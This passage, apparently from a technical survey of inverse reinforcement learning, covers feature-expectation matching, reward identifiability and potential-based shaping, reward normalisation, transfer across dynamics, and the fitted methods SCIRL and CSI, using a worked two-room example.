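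Adversarial imitation works at this level. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes GAIL's objective as minimising D_JS(d_π, d_E) − λH(π), where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only for identical distributions, and H(π) is the policy's entropy. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, uses convex duality to explain how searching for a reward becomes comparing frequencies. For any fixed learner, IRL picks the reward that maximises the expert's advantage over the learner minus a penalty on the reward. This maximum depends only on the difference between the two sets of frequencies, so it acts as a measure of that difference. If the penalty rules out every reward except w·φ(s, a) with w of length at most 1, the measure is the length of μ_E − μ(π), as in Abbeel and Ng. Other penalties give other measures, including GAIL's.

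All of these conditions concern averages. Under a reward of 1 for each step in B, the noisy expert and the mixture both have an expected return of 0.84. The mixture never earns less than 0.67, but one time in five the expert stays in A at the first step and can then earn at most 0.5. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) studies how to reproduce the whole distribution of the expert's returns, which matters when the observer also wants to imitate the expert's attitude to risk. Its policies depend on the reward collected so far as well as the current state. One of its formulations, a linear programme over occupancies, uses the transition probabilities and so is not model-free.

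### The feature expectations of an untried policy

An observer can estimate μ_E without a model by averaging over m demonstrations. With state-action features, as in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025), the estimate is

μ̂_E = (1/m) Σ_i Σ_t γᵗ φ(s_t⁽ⁱ⁾, a_t⁽ⁱ⁾).

Each recording is finite, so the sum omits later steps. The omitted part is small if the recording is long compared with 1/(1 − γ). For example, five steps of the optimal expert give a count for B of 0.94 instead of 1. Having too few demonstrations is a bigger problem. *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* (2010) found that the quality of the learned policy is highly sensitive to errors in the average over demonstrations when they cover only a small part of a large state space.

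Step 3 of the projection algorithm is harder because it requires the feature expectations of a policy that nobody has run. Without a simulator, the learner has to estimate them from records of someone else's behaviour, which may lack the necessary transitions. The learner also has to find the best policy for each new reward in this step, without testing any policies.

### LSTD-μ

Klein, Geist and Pietquin proposed a solution in 2011 in *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning*. It starts from the observation that feature expectations obey a Bellman equation. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted feature sums that follow from taking action a in state s and then following π. Then

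μ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[μ(s', a')],

with a' chosen by π. Each component of this vector is the Q-function for a reward equal to one of the features, so any method for estimating Q from recorded transitions also works here. Klein (2013), in *Contributions à l’apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, gives the details for least-squares temporal differences, the method that solves directly for the end point of repeated regressions.

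The algorithm, LSTD-μ, writes the estimate as μ̂(s, a) = Zᵀφ(s, a). When the same features serve for the reward and for the estimate, as in Klein's experiments, the matrix Z is

Z = [Σₙ φₙ(φₙ − γφ'ₙ)ᵀ + λI]⁻¹ Σₙ φₙφₙᵀ.

Here φₙ is the feature vector of the n-th recorded pair, and φ'ₙ is the feature vector of the recorded next state combined with the action the candidate policy would take there. The term λI keeps the inverse stable. Only φ'ₙ depends on the candidate policy, so the same records can be used for every candidate. One matrix inversion covers all the features, so the method needs about as much computation as estimating a single Q-function. For a reward w·φ(s, a), the vector Zw contains the weights of the Q-function. Z therefore has the same role as the matrix C of Tossou and Dimitrakakis, but for any policy, not only the expert's.

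The noisy expert's short record in the two-room world includes a transition for each of the four pairs. With one entry per pair and λ = 0, LSTD-μ solves

μ(A, go) = (1, 0) + 0.5 μ(B, go) and μ(B, go) = (0, 1) + 0.5 μ(A, go),

which gives μ(A, go) = (1.33, 0.67). This is the exact answer for a policy that always goes, from the record of an expert who does not.

Klein derives an error bound that is the sum of the lowest error the features allow and a term that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of transitions. The bound applies to the average error over the recorded state-action pairs, so it does not limit the error on other pairs.

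Klein tested how much these errors matter in practice by comparing two versions of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on an inverted pendulum, a pole that the learner has to keep upright for up to 3,000 steps. One version used LSTD-μ, and the other used near-exact feature expectations from a simulator. The expert supplied 100 transitions, or ten seconds of balancing, and a random policy supplied the rest of the data. Over 100 repetitions, the two versions performed alike at every data size. Klein concludes that the other half of step 3, finding the best policy for each reward, limited performance, and that by the time there was enough data for this, LSTD-μ was sufficiently accurate too. The random data partly explain this result, since they covered states and actions that a competent balancer would avoid, and LSTD-μ has done much worse on demonstrations alone.

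### Weighting trajectories by their reward

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid evaluating policies one at a time. They look for a probability distribution P over whole trajectories. Its average feature sums must agree with the expert's to within a tolerance ε_i for each feature i. Among the distributions that satisfy this, they choose the one closest to Q, the distribution that a baseline policy produces, where closeness means a small relative entropy Σ P(τ) log(P(τ)/Q(τ)). Solving this problem with Lagrange multipliers θ gives

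P(τ) ∝ Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)),

where f(τ) is the discounted sum of features along trajectory τ. The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. To fit θ_i, the algorithm raises it when the expert's average for feature i exceeds the average under P by more than the tolerance, and lowers it in the opposite case.

The average under P seems to require the dynamics, because the probability of a trajectory is the product of its action probabilities and its transition probabilities. Importance weighting removes the transition probabilities. If the observer samples trajectories with a policy π, each one receives a weight proportional to

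[U(τ)/π(τ)] exp(θ·f(τ)),

where U(τ) and π(τ) are the products of the action probabilities under the baseline policy and the sampling policy. The same transition probabilities appear in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. The observer does have to know the action probabilities of the sampling policy, unless it is also the baseline, in which case the ratio is 1.

Suppose a fair coin chooses the actions in the two-room world. Over three steps from A, the trajectories ABB, ABA, AAB and AAA are equally likely, with discounted counts for B of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The optimal expert's count is 0.75. With θ = 0, the average count is 0.375, so the algorithm raises the weight on B. With a weight of 4, the trajectory ABB counts twenty times as much as AAA, and the average count rises to 0.62. Only an infinite weight would match the expert exactly, but the search stops once the average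 count is within the tolerance.

The example also shows two weaknesses. Coin flips produce any particular sequence of ten actions about once in 1,024 attempts, so when trajectories are long, a few samples that happen to resemble the expert's can dominate the average. And if the door sticks at random, P puts extra weight on trajectories in which the door happened to open, even though no policy can make it less likely to stick.

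Each experiment with relative entropy IRL used ten demonstrations. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, relative entropy IRL and maximum entropy IRL with an estimated model both learned rewards close to the true one. The model was easier to estimate there because the researchers supplied the possible next states, leaving only the success probability to estimate. On a 50-by-50 grid, the model-based method missed the high reward at the goal because its estimated model was inaccurate, while relative entropy IRL came close to the true reward with only ten random trajectories. In both tests, the researchers used the true dynamics to turn the learned rewards into policies, so the results measure the quality of the rewards but don't test planning without a model.

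A third test used the children's game of ball-in-a-cup, in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. No accurate model was available. The researchers recorded 17 human movements, used ten as demonstrations and started the policy search from slightly altered versions of the other seven. With 290 features and 1,000 sampled trajectories, the learned policy caught the ball every time in all three runs.

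### Deep successor features

Both of these approaches used data from outside the demonstrations. Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, use the expert's transitions alone. "Successor features" is another name for the vector μ(s, a). They replace the linear formula of LSTD-μ with a neural network, which they train towards the target

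φ(s, a) + γ Σ_a' π(a'|s') μ(s', a')

for each recorded transition. The max-margin method then updates the reward, and deep Q-learning on the same records finds a policy for it.

The target requires the network's prediction for the action the candidate policy selects in s', even if the expert never took that action there. If the first policy were random, most of these predictions would be guesses, so Lee and colleagues start from a policy close to the expert's. They train an imitation network to predict both the expert's action and the next state, and use its hidden layers as the features φ. The label "model-free" is debatable because this network explicitly predicts the next state, although the later steps use only the features and the starting policy, and do not use the predictor for planning.

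On three standard control tasks (Mountain Car, Cartpole and Acrobot), the method came close to the expert's performance with about a tenth of the demonstrations that LSTD-μ and SCIRL needed. The main test used the records of 17,898 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Each state had 46 measurements, such as blood pressure and heart rate, and the action was one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers measured how often the learned policy's preferred dose matched the clinician's on patients held back from training:

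| Method | Doses that match the clinician's |
|---|---|
| Starting imitation policy alone | 80% |
| Deep successor features | 79% |
| LSTD-μ | 39% |
| SCIRL | 36% |
| Random choice | 20% |

All three IRL methods used the same features and started from the same policy, which agreed with clinicians 80 per cent of the time. LSTD-μ ended with a policy that agreed half as often, which illustrates how errors in estimated feature expectations spoil the learned reward. The deep network avoided this drop but did no better than imitation, and it failed to converge without the imitation network.

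Lee and colleagues reply that imitation was not their goal. They argue that if a planner using the learned reward makes the same choices as clinicians, the reward has captured something of what clinicians want. The learned reward favoured high doses for patients with low blood pressure and a high heart rate, and clinical experts found these patterns sensible. But many rewards could produce the same choices, and nobody knows the true one here, so a match between the planner's doses and the clinicians' is weak evidence that the reward is right.

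### Feature matching since 2024

When an environment is available, *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the search by updating the policy in small steps instead of solving a full reinforcement learning problem for each reward. As in the projection algorithm, the reward weights are proportional to a gap in feature expectations, but here the gap is between the expert and the current policy. Each step moves the policy towards a higher return under that reward, and the algorithm then measures the gap again. It doesn't need a separate classifier trained against the policy, a common source of instability in adversarial imitation.

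In tests on ten simulated control tasks, with one demonstration each and a million environment steps, the method's mean normalised return was 16 per cent higher than that of competing methods, without using the expert's actions. Switching to a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm hardly affected its performance but made the adversarial methods worse. The method learns its features during training, and the features that worked best came from a network that predicts the next state. It needs to interact with an environment, so it would not help with the sepsis records.

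For strictly offline data, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) singles out energy-based distribution matching, the method from *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning*, which aims to match the expert's state-action frequencies. The 2026 paper adds that this method, like most offline ones, depends on idealised assumptions that real data routinely violate. The method uses no next states, so nothing in the data ties the state frequencies it models to the states the learned policy would visit.

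### Matching and maximum likelihood

Many fitted and Bayesian methods have a different aim, which is to find rewards that make the recorded actions probable for a Boltzmann expert. For rewards of the form w·φ(s, a), this is closer to feature matching than it looks. With β = 1, log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V is the soft value. Suppose the likelihood gives step t a weight of γᵗ. After substituting the soft Bellman equation and averaging over the expert's trajectories, the values of successive states cancel and leave

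E[Σ_t γᵗ log π(a_t|s_t)] = w·μ_E − V(s₀).

The soft value V(s₀) is the highest achievable sum of return and entropy, and its derivative with respect to w is μ(π_w), the feature expectations of the softmax policy for w. The derivative of the whole expression is then μ_E − μ(π_w). This is zero at the maximum, so the softmax policy for the most likely reward matches the expert's feature expectations. Maximum causal entropy IRL uses this result by adjusting the reward until the policy's visits match the expert's.

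For the noisy expert and the two room features, the best-fitting reward is 3.35 higher in B than in A. Its softmax policy heads for B with probability 0.84 from either room, while the expert's probabilities are 0.8 from A and 0.9 from B. Despite this difference, the policy's room counts match the expert's exactly. Methods that count every recorded pair equally, or that estimate Q from little data, don't match even the room counts exactly.

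| Method | Aim | Feature expectations it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Projection or max-margin method with LSTD-μ | Match μ_E | The expert's and each candidate policy's |
| Deep successor features | Match μ_E | The expert's and each candidate policy's |
| Relative entropy IRL | Match μ_E within a tolerance | The expert's, plus feature sums of sampled trajectories |
| SCIRL | Give the expert's actions the highest scores | The expert's only |
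| BiCQL-ML | Maximise likelihood | None |
| Reward-prior method of Tossou and Dimitrakakis | Maximise prior times likelihood | None |
| Bayesian IRL of Ramachandran and Amir | Find the posterior over rewards | None |

Klein, Geist and colleagues introduced SCIRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*. It avoids the hardest part of step 3 because it never has to evaluate another policy. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) presents a fitted method that maximises the likelihood of a Boltzmann expert's actions. The paper includes a theorem that the expert has the highest expected return of all policies under the learned reward, but the proof relies on the expert's action being the best one in every visited state. A Boltzmann expert sometimes chooses a worse action, so the theorem does not cover the noisy expert in the two-room world.

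## Why one behaviour fits many rewards

Predicting behaviour under new dynamics and explaining what the expert wants both require the expert's reward, but matching the expert's return does not. Suppose an observer has watched the noisy expert in the two rooms long enough to know the exact probabilities with which it goes from A (0.8) and stays in B (0.9). Even if the observer also knows the dynamics, the discount factor of 0.5, and that the expert follows the softmax rule with soft values and β = 1, infinitely many rewards produce exactly these probabilities.

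Many rewards fit the same policy because the policy supplies fewer independent numbers than the reward table has entries. The table has four entries, but the two probabilities in each room add up to 1, so the policy supplies only two independent numbers. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) make the same count for n states and k actions. They count nk rewards and n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

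### The logarithm of the policy

One fitting reward takes almost no work to find:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s).

To check that the reward log π(a|s) produces the policy π, suppose that the soft value of every state is zero. The Q-function then equals the reward, so the soft value of each state is log Σ_a exp(log π(a|s)) = log 1 = 0, which matches the assumption. Applying the softmax rule to these Q-values gives π. In the two rooms, the rewards are −0.22 for leaving A, −1.61 for staying in A, −0.11 for staying in B and −2.30 for leaving B.

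Behavioural cloning therefore already solves the maximum-likelihood problem if nothing else constrains the reward, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out. Rawat and Rust call the log-policy reward the "trivial estimator". An observer can compute it from shuffled state-action pairs, without any next states, but it contains no more information than the policy. The check above did not use the dynamics or the discount factor, so a softmax agent with this reward would keep the same action probabilities in any environment with the same states and actions. In the rewired rooms, where "go" leaves the agent in place, this agent would fail just as a cloned policy does.

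For a Boltzmann expert who uses the ordinary Q⋆, the reward needs a small correction, which is to subtract the log-probability of the most likely action in each state. The best reward in each state is then zero, so the ordinary optimal values are zero too.

### Potential-based shaping

Starting from any reward that fits, an observer can construct others by choosing a number c(s) for each state and setting

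r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s, a) c(s').

This is potential-based shaping, with c as the potential. Ng and colleagues analysed it for ordinary reinforcement learning in 1999. On average, the agent gains c(s) in its current state and loses γc(s') for the state it enters. One step later it gains c(s'), which after discounting cancels that loss. Over a whole path only c(s₀) is left, and the agent cannot change where it starts.

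The proof for a softmax expert is short. Let Q and V be the soft values under r, and try Q̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c(s) under r̃. Adding the same number to every Q-value in a state raises the soft value by that number, so Ṽ(s) = V(s) + c(s). The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for r̃ is then

r(s, a) + c(s) − γE[c(s')] + γE[V(s') + c(s')] = Q(s, a) + c(s) = Q̃(s, a).

Q̃ is therefore the equation's only solution. The policy is unchanged, because exp(Q̃ − Ṽ) = exp(Q − V). Adding c(s) to every Q-value in state s also raises their ordinary maximum by c(s), so the argument also covers a Boltzmann expert that uses Q⋆.

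There are no other fitting rewards. Because Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) for a softmax expert, the soft Bellman equation rearranges to

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s, a) V(s').

Every reward that fits the policy is the log-policy reward shaped by the fitting reward's own soft values, V. Cao and colleagues prove that, conversely, any choice of V gives exactly one fitting reward, so V cannot be inferred from the policy alone. The expert's choices show how attractive an action is compared with the alternatives, but not how much of that attraction comes from the immediate reward and how much from the state the action leads to.

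### Choosing one reward by normalisation

A normalisation is an added condition that picks one reward out of the many that fit the observed behaviour. The behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined, so one condition per state is enough. The most common choice is to fix the reward of a reference action, or anchor, in every state.

Suppose the observer sets the reward for "stay" to zero in both rooms. The formula above gives log 0.2 + V(A) − 0.5V(A) = 0 for staying in A, so V(A) = 3.22. The same calculation in B gives V(B) = 0.21. The remaining two rewards follow:

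r(A, go) = log 0.8 + 3.22 − 0.5 × 0.21 = 2.89

r(B, go) = log 0.1 + 0.21 − 0.5 × 3.22 = −3.70

Setting the reward for "go" to zero instead gives V(A) = 1.83 and V(B) = 3.22, with different rewards:

| Reward | Go from A | Stay in A | Stay in B | Go from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-policy | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| Zero for "stay" | 2.89 | 0 | 0 | −3.70 |
| Zero for "go" | 0 | −0.69 | 1.50 | 0 |

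All three rewards reproduce 0.8 and 0.9 exactly. Shaping the stay-zero reward with c(A) = −1.39 and c(B) = 3.01 turns it into the go-zero reward. In larger problems, fitted methods compute the normalised reward by classification and regression.

Sometimes a normalisation rests on real knowledge. Kang explains that in Rust's study of when a bus company replaces engines, the anchor is replacement, because the cost of a new engine is specified in the model and does not need to be estimated. Rawat and Rust describe an application to serialised fiction in which the anchor is stopping reading. A reader who stops gets nothing more from the story, so a reward of zero is credible.

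More general conditions have the form Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s), where the observer chooses the weights μ and the target g. With equal weights and a target of zero, the rewards in each state add up to zero. This choice is convenient but seldom reflects anything the observer knows. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests a better-founded choice for medicine. If separate records contain patients' outcomes under standard care, the average outcome in each state can serve as g(s), and the action probabilities of standard care can serve as μ.

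Kang calls an anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit which policies the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even when the fit is perfect. Both are right, and Kang's point makes a wrong anchor more troublesome. Some reward that satisfies the anchor will fit whatever the expert does, so no amount of behaviour in one environment can show that the anchor is wrong.

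### Locking the door

Suppose someone locks the door between the rooms, so that both actions leave the agent where it is. The softmax probabilities then depend only on the difference between the two immediate rewards. In A, the stay-zero reward favours "go" by 2.89, which gives "go" a probability of 0.95. The go-zero reward favours it by only 0.69, which gives a probability of 0.67. In B, the corresponding probabilities of "stay" are 0.98 and 0.82. The log-policy reward gives 0.8 for "go" in A and 0.9 for "stay" in B, whether or not the door is locked.

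The record provides no evidence for any one of these predictions over the others, and it doesn't show what the expert wants. Under the stay-zero reward, the expert enjoys leaving A, dislikes leaving B and is indifferent to staying in either room. Under the go-zero reward, the expert likes staying in B and mildly dislikes staying in A. Each table reflects the normalisation as much as the behaviour, so neither is a reliable list of the expert's motives.

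The problem is worse if the reward may also depend on the next state. In the original record, nobody chose "go" in A and remained there, so nothing constrains the reward for that transition, which is the one that matters once the door locks. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any average value. This holds even if the observer knows the expert's Q-function. For rewards of the form r(s, a), knowing the Q-function would determine the reward, and knowing only the policy would leave no ambiguity except shaping.

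Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to carry a normalised reward to an environment with different dynamics or a different discount factor. The observer has the expert's transitions from the old environment and reward-free transitions from the new one. One method estimates the reward first and then plans with it, so errors in the estimate carry over into the planning. Solving the Bellman equations of both environments together removes the main effect of one such error, the failure of the estimated values to satisfy the old environment's equation exactly. But with unlimited data the two methods give the same answer, which depends on the normalisation, so a better estimator can't correct a poor choice of normalisation.

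### What all fitting rewards agree on

Some conclusions don't depend on which fitting reward the observer picks. Shaping changes the expected return of every policy from state s by the same amount, c(s), so the difference between two policies' returns stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves this for any pair of policies under the original dynamics and discount factor. The returns of two policies that start in A illustrate it:

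| Reward | Go from A, stay in B | Always go | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-policy | −0.33 | −1.83 | 1.50 |
| Zero for "stay" | 2.89 | 1.39 | 1.50 |
| Zero for "go" | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |

An observer who only wants to rank policies in the expert's own environment can therefore use the log-policy reward and skip the normalisation. The dynamics still matter, because ranking policies requires working out where each one leads.

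Fitting rewards also lead to the same prediction when payoffs change by a known amount and the dynamics stay the same. Suppose the reward for each "go" falls by 1. Two fitting rewards still differ by a shaping term after this change, so they predict the same new behaviour. In the two rooms, the probability of going from A falls to 0.68 and that of staying in B rises to 0.97, whichever row of the table the observer starts from. Predicting the effect of this change is thus much safer than predicting the effect of a locked door, which changes the dynamics. Rawat and Rust report that economists have found whole classes of such robust predictions.

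### Watching the expert in more than one environment

Rewards that fit the same behaviour can lead to different behaviour under new dynamics, so observing the expert under new dynamics can distinguish between them. If the observer also watches the expert with the door locked and finds that the expert chooses "go" in A half the time, both actions in A must have the same immediate reward.

With the door working, the log-odds of "go" in A were log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. All of this must come from future value, so 0.5[V(B) − V(A)] = 1.39. In B, the log-odds of "stay" were log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Future value accounts for 1.39 of this, and the other 0.81 is the immediate advantage of staying. The reward is therefore 0 for either action in A, 2.89 for staying in B and 2.08 for going from B, plus an arbitrary constant that doesn't affect behaviour. No choice of constant makes this reward satisfy either of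 the two normalisations.

The calculation also implies that the expert should stay in B with probability 0.69 when the door is locked. If the observed frequency were different, no single reward could explain the behaviour in both environments.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two softmax experts who share a reward but differ in their dynamics or discount factors. Each environment gives its own formula for the fitting rewards, and setting the two formulas equal produces a system of linear equations in the two sets of soft values. The reward is unique up to a constant if the pair of environments is "value-distinguishing". This means that the equations

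w(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s, a) w(s') = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_s' P̃(s'|s, a) w̃(s'), for all s and a,

hold only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes failure in terms of shaping: two environments can't identify the reward if one potential in the first and another in the second lead to the same shaped reward.

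A second discount factor is enough in the two rooms, even with the same door. For example, an expert with a discount factor of zero ignores the future, so their log-odds are differences in immediate reward. A known deadline works similarly. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward doesn't change over time and the final payoff is known, behaviour over a limited number of steps can identify the reward. Two steps from A are enough here. The last choice in each room depends only on immediate rewards, and comparing it with the first choice in A shows how much more B is worth.

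These results assume exact probabilities. Suppose the second environment differs from the original only in that the door sticks one time in a hundred. The pair is value-distinguishing, but the probability of "go" in A is 0.801 under the stay-zero reward and 0.799 under the go-zero reward. Telling these apart would take more than 100,000 recorded visits to A. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that the linear system must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies must not cause large errors in the reward.

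The same near-agreement is also useful, because a reward inferred in one environment still predicts well after a very small change. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a reward learned from a single expert transfers to small changes in the dynamics, while one learned from two experts with sufficiently different dynamics transfers to any dynamics. According to Rawat and Rust's summary, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that linearly independent transition matrices across environments guarantee transfer even if the observer cannot recover the full reward.

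In 2026 Villin and colleagues made the choice of environments part of the algorithm. Their learner first collects demonstrations under each available set of dynamics in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it collects demonstrations wherever they would reveal most about the parts that remain uncertain. Demonstrations give no information about changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same, such as adding a shaping term, however many the expert provides. After n rounds, the worst loss across the available dynamics shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of dynamics. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to transfer equally well.

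The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner must solve the planning problem under each candidate set of dynamics. The approach suits a laboratory that can change an object's weight or friction before each demonstration. A hospital can't change how its patients respond to a drug, and old records usually come from a single environment.

### Restricting the reward

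Without a second environment, the observer can restrict the candidate rewards, commonly to those that depend only on the state. According to Kang, behaviour then identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if every non-constant potential would add a term that depends on the action. The working door meets this condition because "go" and "stay" lead to different rooms. When the door is locked, both actions lead to the same next state, so under any state-only reward the expert chooses each with equal probability, and the observer learns nothing about the reward from those choices.

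This restriction, unlike an anchor, can conflict with the data. For example, no reward based on the room alone can reproduce both of the noisy expert's probabilities. Even a close fit doesn't prove that the restriction is correct, because the expert may have preferences about actions that the restricted reward counts as part of a room's value.

Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds the restriction into its classifier. One network represents the reward and another represents the potential, and only the reward is meant to carry over to new dynamics. In a test that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. The ant trained with GAIL failed completely, while the reward from adversarial IRL let the agent learn to crawl.

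Kang lists four conditions for a valid separation: a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, enough connections between states and data that covers them, and training that reaches its exact optimum. If any one fails, the shaping ambiguity can return. Even at the optimum, the classifier directly learns only log π(a|s), the reward that was available from the start. The crawling ant is evidence that the separation can work in practice, but few real tasks satisfy all four conditions.

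### Noise as information and the optimal expert

Skalse and colleagues classify data sources by which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged. A policy computed with soft values and a Boltzmann policy based on Q⋆ leave exactly the same ambiguity about the reward. If the observer sees only demonstrations from certain starting states, the rewards of states that can't be reached from them can also take any value. Combining two sources helps when each rules out rewards that the other allows, but in a fixed environment most sources leave similar ambiguity.

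Comparisons can be much more informative. Suppose a person compares short fragments of behaviour and chooses the one with the higher return, subject to softmax noise. Unlimited comparisons of all possible fragments then determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The noise is essential because how often the person prefers one fragment shows how much higher its return is, whereas error-free choices would reveal only how the fragments rank.

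For the same reason, an exactly optimal expert reveals less about the reward than a noisy one. To fit the optimal expert in the two rooms, the observer can choose any values V(A) and V(B), give the expert's actions the rewards V(A) − 0.5V(B) and 0.5V(B), and give each of the other actions any reward that makes it worse. The noisy expert's log-odds would fix how much worse, but here the size of each gap is also free, so all four rewards can vary within a range. This advantage of noisy data depends on the expert's noise following the softmax rule, and determining the reward's scale requires knowing β.

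Locking the door again distinguishes between rewards that fit the behaviour equally well. Once the door locks, the optimal expert in A is indifferent between its actions if the reward is 1 for every action in B, but "go" is still its best action if the reward is 1 for going from A and for staying in B.

Some researchers describe all the possible rewards instead of choosing one. For an optimal expert, the feasible set contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) show in *Reward Compatibility* that no algorithm can learn this set efficiently in general when there are very many states, even if rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. They propose grading each reward by how far the expert's return under it falls short of the best achievable return. If the reward is 1 for each step in B, a policy that always goes earns 0.67 from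 A and the best policy earns 1, so the shortfall is 0.33. This grading also works for experts who are not quite optimal, and an algorithm can check one candidate reward at a time. The ambiguity remains, because a reward of zero everywhere gives every expert a shortfall of zero.

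## Fitted IRL for an expert assumed to be optimal

The projection algorithm solves a new planning problem for every candidate reward. Between about 2012 and 2020, researchers developed several methods that avoid this by using supervised learning on a fixed set of records. These methods assume an optimal expert, whereas later fitted methods mostly assume a noisy one.

SCIRL and CSI, the two best-known methods of this kind, build on a similarity between classifiers and optimal agents that *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* points out. Many classifiers score every possible label and predict the one with the highest score. A classifier of this kind trained to predict the expert's action from the state picks the action with the highest score q(s, a), just as an optimal agent picks the action with the highest Q⋆(s, a). However, Q-values in one state depend on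 those in the states that follow, and ordinary classification does not link scores this way. SCIRL adds this link before training the classifier, and CSI adds it afterwards.

### SCIRL

Suppose that the reward is w·φ(s), and let μ_E(s, a) be the discounted feature sums that follow from taking action a in state s and then acting as the expert does. The expert's Q-function is then w·μ_E(s, a), with the same weights as the reward. Klein and colleagues therefore estimate μ_E(s, a), for instance with LSTD-μ, and use the estimates as the classifier's inputs. Training finds the w that minimises

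(1/N) Σ_i [max_a (w·μ̂_E(s_i, a) + L(s_i, a)) − w·μ̂_E(s_i, a_i)] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The margin L(s_i, a) is 0 for the expert's action a_i and 1 for any other action. The term in square brackets is zero only if the expert's action scores at least 1 higher than every other action, and the last term keeps the weights small. The trained w serves directly as the reward weights, so the method never has to plan with a candidate reward.

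In the two rooms, with one feature per room, the optimal expert's feature expectations are (1, 1) for going from A and (0, 2) for staying in B. For the alternatives, they are (1.5, 0.5) for staying in A and (0.5, 1.5) for going from B. In each room, the value of the expert's action exceeds that of the alternative by half the difference between the weights on B and A. With a small λ, training gives a reward of −1 in A and 1 in B, which makes the expert's policy the only optimal one.

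Klein and colleagues prove that the learned reward r satisfies

E[V⋆(s) − V^E(s)] ≤ C/(1 − γ) · [ε_Q + 2γ‖r‖_∞ ε_c/(1 − γ)].

The left-hand side is how far the expert's return under r falls short of the best achievable return, averaged over the states the expert visits in the long run. On the right, ε_c is the probability that the classifier disagrees with the expert, ε_Q measures how unevenly errors in μ̂_E affect the scores of different actions, and ‖r‖_∞ is the largest absolute value of the reward. The coefficient C grows when other policies can often reach states that the expert rarely visits. In the two rooms, C is infinite because the optimal expert eventually stays in B while other policies can return to A, so the bound guarantees nothing.

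A reward of zero also makes the left-hand side zero. Klein and colleagues reply that training is very unlikely to produce zero weights, because they would leave the classifier choosing at random, which gives the worst possible classification error. The bound is also limited because it concerns how well the expert does under the learned reward, whereas someone who trains an agent on that reward wants to know how well the agent does under the expert's own reward.

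The proof assumes a deterministic expert, who always takes the same action in a given state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* makes the stronger claim that SCIRL can be applied only to such experts. With the noisy expert in the two rooms, a classifier that always predicts the more common action is still wrong about 11 per cent of the time in the long run, so ε_c can't fall below that. The expert's rarer choices also push the weights in the wrong direction during training.

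### CSI

Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, start with an ordinary classifier and bring in the next states afterwards. Their method, cascaded supervised IRL (CSI), has three steps:

1. Train any score-based classifier on the expert's state-action pairs to obtain q(s, a).
2. For each recorded transition, compute r̂ = q(s, a) − γ max_a' q(s', a').
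3. Fit a regression that predicts r̂ from (s, a), and use its predictions as the reward.

Step 2 is the Bellman equation solved for the reward. To see why it works, define

r_q(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s, a) max_a' q(s', a').

Moving the last term to the other side gives the Bellman optimality equation for the reward r_q, with q in place of Q⋆. That equation has exactly one solution, so q is the optimal Q-function for r_q. The classifier's choice has the highest q in every state, so it is optimal for r_q, whatever the scores are. If the classifier's choice always matches the expert's, the expert is optimal for r_q too.

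A single r̂ depends on which next state occurred, but the regression averages over the recorded next states, so the method doesn't need P(s'|s, a). The classifier needs the expert's records. The transitions for the regression can come from any policy and should ideally include actions the expert avoids.

Klein gives the corresponding bound in his thesis:

E[V⋆(s) − V^E(s)] ≤ [ε_c Δ_q + ε_r(1 + C')]/(1 − γ).

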